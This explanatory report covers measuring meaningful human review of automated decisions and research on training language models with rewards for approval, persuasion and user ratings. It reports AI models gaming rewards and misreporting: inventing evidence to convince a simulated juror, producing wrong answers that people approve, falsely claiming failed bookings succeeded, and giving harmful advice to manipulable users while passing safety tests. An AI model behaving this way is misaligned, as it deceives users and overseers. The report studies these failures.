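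Data protection law treats a decision differently if a machine effectively makes it alone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that under EU guidelines a reviewer who approves every score automatically doesn't count as human involvement. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to make most such decisions about people, but if the effects are significant they must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision and have a person review it.

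The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, tells organisations in its older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high agreement rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that reviewers aren't assessing the output.

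Under the ICO's newer draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer needs the training to understand the system and the authority to change its decision, and must consider the relevant information before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The draft dates from March 2026, and in November the regulator's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

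A moderate agreement rate can also hide a lack of review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports on employers who use software to score job applicants. Most of these employers believed the software only supported their decisions, but the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 60 of 100 applicants and advancing 40. A manager rejects the 60 without reading their applications, then studies the other 40 carefully and turns down 20 of them. The agreement rate is only 80%, even though most of the applicants got no human review.

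Meaningful review and good decisions are also different goals. Most of the judges in the bail study were free to override the algorithm and often did, which made their decisions worse. The EU's data protection supervisor has warned that adding a person to an automated process doesn't guarantee better outcomes, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. A regulator may still want a person to be responsible for a decision, to hear an objection or consider circumstances that the software ignores. If the software is accurate and nobody checks it, the vendor and the regulator can both be right about the same agreement rate.

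### Finding out what near-total agreement means

Suppose a public agency uses AI to recommend whether people qualify for a benefit, and its staff agree with 990 of 1,000 recommendations. The agency could have experts reassess a random sample of the claims, including ones where staff and AI agreed. If the sample suggests that the AI was wrong about 30 of the 1,000, staff corrected at most ten of those errors, because they overrode the AI only ten times, and at least 20 wrong recommendations went through.

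The agency could also ask staff to decide some claims before they see the AI's recommendation. If their decisions still match it 99% of the time, the high agreement rate is not a sign of carelessness. If only 85% match, seeing the recommendation must be changing many of their decisions, and the experts' reassessment can show whether it improves them.

The agency could plant errors to test whether staff notice them. The ICO's audit advice, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Staff who catch 40 of 50 planted errors are clearly reviewing the claims, while staff who catch two probably aren't. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones, because absurd ones are easy to spot, and the agency must correct any that staff miss before they affect a claimant. Planting too many may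 also make staff more alert than usual.

Records of how staff work are easier to collect but less conclusive. The ICO recommends manageable caseloads and a log of overrides with the reasons for them. A reviewer who decides 200 claims in an hour averages 18 seconds on each and can't have read much of the evidence. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a claim may have been distracted, and one who has to give reasons may paste in the same sentence every time.

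## Training experiments that reward approval or belief change

An agency that misreads its agreement rate may draw the wrong conclusion about its staff, but training an AI to raise that rate changes the recommendations themselves. Several research teams have tried such training on a small scale by rewarding language models when a listener changed their mind, preferred the model's answer or gave it a thumbs-up. In most of these experiments, another language model played the listener.

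### What the reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its argument convinces a listener. A sound argument and one with an invented fact then earn the same reward if both convince, so training favours whichever kind of convincing argument the model produces more easily.

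Imagine that the model writes 100 arguments for a claim, 20 of which contain an invented fact. The developer keeps the arguments that convinced the listener and trains the model to imitate them:

| | Sound arguments that convince | Invented arguments that convince | Share of invention in the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds convince equally often | 20 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 20% |
| Invention convinces more often | 20 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 43% |
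| The listener can check facts | 20 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 5% |

If sound and invented arguments convince equally often, training leaves the share of invented ones at 20%. If invented arguments convince more often, their share rises to 43%, and a second round would raise it to 69%. If the listener can check facts, the effect reverses and the model becomes more honest, even though nobody rewarded honesty. This can also happen without any checking if the evidence is strong enough that sound arguments convince more often than invented ones.

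Approval can work in the same way. Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the assistant is then optimised to score well on those predictions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes an assistant more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a user's false belief. If a share *p* of its answers endorse the belief before training, the share afterwards, in an idealised version of RLHF, is

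$$p' = \frac{p\,w_{\text{endorse}}}{p\,w_{\text{endorse}} + (1-p)\,w_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $w_{\text{endorse}}$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the answers that endorse the belief, and $w_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the answers that correct it, where *r* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. If the endorsing answers have twice the weight of the correcting ones, training raises the rate of endorsing the false belief from 30% to 46%, or from 1% to only 2%, so it has little effect on a model that rarely endorsed the belief beforehand.

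To see how often reward models favour endorsement, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that went along scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those prompts but less sycophantic, and so more truthful, on the other 60% to 70%.

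Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, this penalty would bring the 46% back down to 30%. To apply it, the developer would need software that reliably detects agreement and would have to know during training which of the users' beliefs are false.

### A model trained to win convictions

Belief change is an attractive reward for training a persuasive model because it gives feedback on every conversation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards the model after each turn for the change in the listener's belief. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues looked at what else a model learns from such a reward.

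The researchers used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. One language model played the prosecutor and another played a juror. The prosecutor argued for conviction in three rounds, and after each round the juror stated a probability of convicting. Of the two models, only the prosecutor could see the list of evidence. The researchers could check the prosecutor's claims against the list, but the juror could not.

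The prosecutors were two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's probability of convicting at the start, $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third round, and $r_f$ is a score for laying out the answer in the required format. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the prosecutor's claims are true, although the instructions did tell the model to be honest.

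With a "stubborn" juror, whose belief started at 0.1, the smaller model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 over 100 training steps, and the larger model's rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so on average the trained prosecutors made the juror almost certain to convict. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief".

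The trained model was more likely to invent claims when the juror was harder to convince. With a neutral juror, who started at 0.5, 73% of its performances contained at least one invented claim, compared with nearly all of them with the stubborn juror. This fits the mechanism, since a prosecutor who has to move the juror further is more likely to run out of real evidence.

After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two tasks they had not trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

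Wei and colleagues also checked which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, controlling for differences between trials and prompts. Misrepresenting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing facts were among the most successful. Some legitimate strategies, such as appeals to logic, were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favor honest persuasion over dishonest persuasion.

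The models may have invented some of the claims unintentionally. When the researchers showed the models their own invented claims next to the real evidence, models from later in training were more likely to accept the same claims as true. They made this mistake more often when still playing the prosecutor. A developer who looks only for deliberate lies could therefore miss part of the problem.

The main limit of the experiment is that the juror was a model that could not see the evidence. A real juror would also hear from the defence. The model that played the juror also identified the invented claims. The prosecutors were much smaller than today's leading models, which might more easily find honest ways to persuade or might invent claims more convincingly.

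### What reduced the invention, and what it cost

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models which strategies were forbidden helped a little at first, and training them beforehand on examples of honest persuasion helped more. After training on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller model initially used 45% fewer illegitimate strategies. But much of the benefit disappeared once the researchers resumed rewarding belief change alone. In some cases the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

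Training taught the models to tell real evidence from invented evidence almost perfectly, but they still used about as many illegitimate strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of illegitimate strategy that appeared in a performance, and after 200 steps the two models used 55% to 57% fewer of them. But persuasion improved much less than in the original experiment, with the smaller model's belief shift rising by 27% instead of about 76%. Combining the penalty with the GPT-5.4 mini examples gave the best results. It cut illegitimate strategies by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, while their belief shifts rose by 31% and 49%.

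The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts, perhaps partly because a performance lost 0.3 for containing invented facts, however many there were. Once the model had invented one fact, inventing more did not increase the penalty. A penalty for each invented claim might work better, but it would need an auditor that could count them reliably.

### Persuasion tested on real people

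El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also trained small models on a simulated audience but then tested one of them on people. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities. Training favoured the messages that most of this audience preferred. El and Zou then measured misrepresentation of products, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. These increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original version.

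Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure is a 189% rise in disinformation in social-media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Another model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after the same training.

When real people compared sales pitches from one trained model with pitches from its original version, they preferred the trained model's 56% of the time. Misrepresentation in the trained model's pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to explain the preference, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing.

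*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change the person's opinion. The researchers rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, using an AI system they had validated against professional fact-checkers.

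Researchers tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. The first was to train it to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. The assistant drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This method doesn't retrain the assistant, but it favours the same kinds of reply as training with a reward for belief change would.

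| Comparison | Difference in opinion change | Difference in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models, with and without the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models, with and without imitation training | +0.3 points (may be chance) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Imitating persuasive conversations made them more accurate without a clear gain in persuasion. The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions shows a larger trade-off, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between them, so it is weak evidence about which training method caused the trade-off.

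Instructions had a similar effect. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to focus on facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims of any kind, but their accuracy tended to fall when they did so. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since a large Llama model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a conversation contained 22 factual claims, of which 30% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

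This might also explain part of the courtroom result. A prosecutor with a short list of evidence must invent some to offer more, and a juror who cannot check the evidence may respond to how much there is.

Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, probably because they had more factual knowledge. A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate, but the study's reward for persuasion reduced accuracy.

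Optimising for persuasion can also fail. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read political texts by models at different stages of training. Training a model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change modestly, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier version. Training it further to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing (0.03). Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the reverse about imitation and reward. The two studies used different training data, and one used conversations while the other used fixed texts, so neither ranking of the methods is likely to hold everywhere.

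### Higher approval without more correct answers

An earlier, widely cited experiment rewarded approval instead of belief change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Before and after training, people judged whether the outputs were correct. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each. The ten student programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

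For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of answers to this kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For programs, a simple rule stood in for human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before training | Wrong outputs that people approved, after training |
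|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. A team that tracked approval would have thought the models had improved, but their mistakes had become harder to spot. On the story questions, the trained model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to write. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, but people could easily see that it was wrong.

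### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally intended to build on this work. When they reran the training on story questions, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They checked the code and found two problems.

First, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened version. Second, the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. Because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the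 model could learn almost nothing except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

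When the full stories were removed again but the other changes were kept, the model learned little, which suggests that the text was essential for the gain in accuracy. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made a difference.

The critics, Chandna and colleagues, say the original authors consider the missing information part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information and cannot always check a long text. The first author pointed out that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other help assessing arguments, and that the 2024 paper presents its setup as ordinary practice without mentioning the shortened stories.

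The critics did not rerun the human study, so they left open whether a model that is right 72% of the time had still become better at defending the other 28% of its answers. They also retrained only one of the three versions. The programming task has a milder form of the problem, since the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

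The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and better evidence about cases where the model cannot find the truth and the reward cannot detect it. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Thumbs-up from users

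Feedback from users differs from feedback from paid evaluators in a way that matters for training. A model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will score its answer, but it may know a lot about the user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model can use that knowledge. (Micah Carroll also worked on the critique of the 2024 paper.)

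Researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book tickets or restaurant tables, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and after training the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users described a harmful temptation, such as returning to heroin, and the model learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings when it did.

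The researchers had written these users to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't surprising that the model learned it. They learned more when they made only 2% of the users in the second task easy to manipulate. The model could identify these users from notes from earlier conversations that described their personalities, and it learned to give them harmful advice while still treating the others appropriately.

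If a model harms only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, an average would hardly show the harm, because at least 98% of the model's conversations look fine and the harmed users give high ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the harm, with scores about the same as before the training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini screen out harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. That often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one form of deception with another. For example, one user was considering a film festival pass but worried about reading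 subtitles. The model trained without screening invented dates and a price, while the one trained with screening kept quiet about the error and suggested that the user try subtitles on something shorter before buying a pass.

The study shows that a developer can't rule out the problem just because most users give sensible ratings. It involved no real users, and it doesn't estimate how many people would reward this kind of behaviour.

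### Rewards that favoured accuracy

Some rewards for winning an argument do favour accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts, with another language model as the judge. The judge answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Its accuracy did not improve when a model was trained to persuade it without an opponent. Both kinds of training rewarded convincing the judge, but in a debate the opponent could expose anything a debater made up.

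*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that, even without an opponent, small models rewarded for changing a simulated listener's belief learned to include more information and make better-calibrated claims. Their gains carried over to listeners they had not trained with. More information is not necessarily accurate information, as the political conversations showed, but the result suggests that rewarding belief change doesn't always lead to fabrication like that in the courtroom.

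Wen and colleagues also trained models that earned a reward only for a right answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the approval training. On the story questions, the explanations were often unconvincing because the model wasn't rewarded for improving them. A developer who used approval to choose between the two kinds of training would have picked the approval training, which didn't make the model more correct.

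| Experiment | What decided the reward | Could it check the facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Simulated juror | No | More invented claims |
| Wen and colleagues, story questions | Reward model without the story | No | More approval, no more correct answers |
| Williams and colleagues, bookings | Simulated users | No | False reports of success |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in people's opinions | No | More persuasion, slightly less accuracy |
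| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge who heard both sides | Partly, through the opponent | More accurate judgments |
| Chandna and colleagues | Reward model with the story | Yes | More correct answers |
| Wen and colleagues, correctness reward | Answer key or full set of tests | Yes | More correct answers |

Most of the harm in these experiments came from rewards given by judges who could not check the facts. But checking would not have helped in every case. The simulated user who wanted heroin could see what the chatbot was recommending, and gave the recommendation a thumbs-up because it was welcome. Similarly, some of the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested may score agreement highly because the people who trained them liked it, whether or not those people knew the facts. More information would not remove this incentive. Developers would have to change what they reward, and might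 have to accept lower approval as a result.

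## Acceptance and user ratings in deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants collect far more data on user approval than any experiment could. Programmers accept or ignore millions of code suggestions, and chat users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies use these responses to compare new versions of a product and sometimes to train it.

### From acceptance rate to retained characters

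GitHub Copilot suggests code in grey text while a programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. GitHub's *Research*, a 2022 article, compared usage logs with survey answers from more than 2,000 American developers about whether Copilot made them more productive. Several usage measures rose with reported productivity, including the number of characters Copilot contributed, but acceptance rate was the most strongly related to it. Developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point.

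The acceptance rate was therefore a reasonable sign of which developers found Copilot useful. But the study compared different developers, so it couldn't show that raising the rate would make any of them more productive. For example, people who write a lot of routine code might accept more suggestions and also save more time, but they would gain nothing if Copilot raised its acceptance rate by offering them easier suggestions.

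In a later article, *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realised that focusing on the rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, and developers told it that this didn't reflect what they needed.

Programmers accept short suggestions more often because fewer lines can be wrong. Suppose each line that Copilot writes has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the other lines. A five-line suggestion is then entirely right only 59% of the time. If Copilot offers the lines one at a time, the programmer can accept about 90% of them. The code is no better, but the programmer has to stop and check five suggestions instead of one.

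Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether choosing suggestions by their predicted acceptance would favor short ones. They trained a model on records of which Copilot suggestions programmers had accepted, then used it to score possible suggestions for 164 Python problems. Each candidate was the opening part of a correct solution, ranging from a single token to the full solution. When the program already contained at least the first line of the solution, the top-scoring candidate for over 60 of the problems covered no more than a fifth of the solution. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. The model did not favor short suggestions when it had only a description of the problem. It was also trained only on suggestions that Copilot had displayed, which may already have been short.

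GitHub's remedy was to optimise for other measures as well, including "accepted and retained characters", which counts the characters from accepted suggestions that stay in the code. An invented example with 100 suggestions from each of four tools shows what this changes:

| Kind of suggestion | Accepted | Characters in each | Characters kept from each | Accepted and retained characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
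| Short fragments | 40 | 10 | 10 | 400 |
| Long drafts that programmers mostly delete | 30 | 200 | 10 | 300 |
| Useful blocks of code | 25 | 100 | 80 | 2,000 |
| The same blocks with needless comments | 25 | 160 | 140 | 3,500 |

The fragments have the highest acceptance rate. On retained characters, the useful blocks score well above both the fragments and the drafts, but the padded blocks score higher still. GitHub saw similar padding when it trained a model with reinforcement learning. An early version favoured longer completions too strongly and added too many comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores), so GitHub began to penalise unnecessary comments.

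Counting retained characters also misses unnoticed errors, because a line with a security flaw scores as well as a sound one for as long as it stays in the program. A suggestion that gives the programmer a good idea but is then deleted scores nothing, and the measure ignores the time people spend reading suggestions.

GitHub therefore uses other checks before it releases a model. It inserts the model's suggestions into existing projects and checks whether the code still builds and passes its tests. A separate language model scores the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and staff and experts in particular programming languages try them out. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. One new model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut the delay before suggestions appeared by 35%.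 These figures suggest that programmers liked the suggestions more, but they don't measure whether the resulting programs had fewer bugs.

### Raising the rate by showing less

A company can also raise the acceptance rate without changing the suggestions, by hiding the ones people are likely to reject. Mozannar and colleagues estimated the effect using two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had accepted about a fifth of the suggestions they saw. The researchers trained a model to predict acceptance and applied it to suggestions it hadn't seen before. At one setting, the model would have hidden 53% of those suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91% of the hidden ones.

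| Per 100 original suggestions | Show everything | Hide likely rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 47 |
| Accepted | 22.5 | 17.9 |
| Rejected | 77.5 | 29.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 38% |

The acceptance rate rises by more than 15 points, although programmers accept a fifth fewer suggestions and none of the suggestions has improved. (The paper puts the new rate at 45.6%, which the researchers expected to be too high. The table counts the suggestions directly.)

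Hiding suggestions may still help, because every suggestion takes time to read. Mozannar and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, a suggestion is worth showing only if the chance that the programmer will accept it is above

$$P^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting it} - \text{time to edit it after accepting it}}$$

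Suppose checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, editing an accepted one takes 20, writing the code by hand takes 45, and there is no wait. Then *P*\* is 5/25, or 20%. Hiding the 53 suggestions in the table saves about 265 seconds of checking. It also hides 4.6 suggestions that programmers would have accepted, and writing that code by hand adds 25 seconds for each, or 115 seconds in all. The net saving is two and a half minutes. But if checking takes only one second, hiding the suggestions saves 53 seconds and adds 115, a net loss of about a minute. The acceptance rate rises to 38% in both cases.

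Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well from Copilot's records, and they say only a user study could show whether hiding suggestions makes programmers more productive. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers labelled recordings of their own work with what they were doing, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about something else. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy in predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. A programmer may therefore reject a good suggestion because they are busy.

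GitHub has published figures for three updates to another Copilot feature, which predicts the next change a programmer will make to existing code. Taking them as relative changes, it is possible to calculate how many suggestions people accepted:

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
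| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April update had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but gives the best evidence that suggestions improved, because programmers saw more suggestions and still accepted a larger share. The May and November updates may have been improvements too. Programmers had complained of too many suggestions, and in May they accepted as many as before with fewer interruptions. But the acceptance rate alone can't show whether the suggestions got better or the assistant showed fewer of them at bad moments.

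### Developers who felt faster

The 2022 case for the acceptance rate relied on developers' own reports of their productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such reports are. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

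The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing or correcting its output. Accepting code could therefore lead to more work. Some developers also said that using AI took less effort, which is a benefit in itself and may be why the work felt faster.

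The trial is compatible with GitHub's finding. If all developers overestimate their gains by about the same amount, those who report the largest gains may still benefit most. However, a company that checks its acceptance rate only against what users report could conclude that a tool saves time when it doesn't.

The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the original developers (from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), although both ranges include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead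 of $150, may have deterred others.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. If AI helps most on such tasks, the first trial may have overstated the slowdown.

Meanwhile, people's estimates of their own gains have grown. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't really need.

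METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

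### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

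The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to revealing the problem. They measured users' thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings. If users like an assistant to agree with them, training on their ratings makes it more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in the A/B tests. The expert testers were more useful because they asked whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, rather than whether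 people liked it.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, OpenAI announced changes to how it evaluates models:

- It was adding tests for sycophancy to the checks it runs before a release.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress.
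- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

The value of these commitments depends on how OpenAI applies them when a popular model fails one of the new checks. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when users notice the consequences of bad advice, but it will help less when they go on believing something false.

### Ratings of Claude conversations

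In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied how people rate conversations that could lead them astray. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The team looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude might distort a person's beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. Examples include confirming someone's self-diagnosis without caveats, declaring a partner "toxic" and writing a complete message for the user to send to a relative.

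Anthropic found that severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions was rare in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential for each kind of distortion appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of people.

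Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Ratings fell below the baseline when the conversation showed signs that a user had adopted a value judgment or acted on advice in a way that conflicted with their own values. Some users, for instance, sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The lower ratings are partly a result of the method, which counted expressions of regret among those signs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than the baseline, apparently because they did not know that anything had gone wrong.

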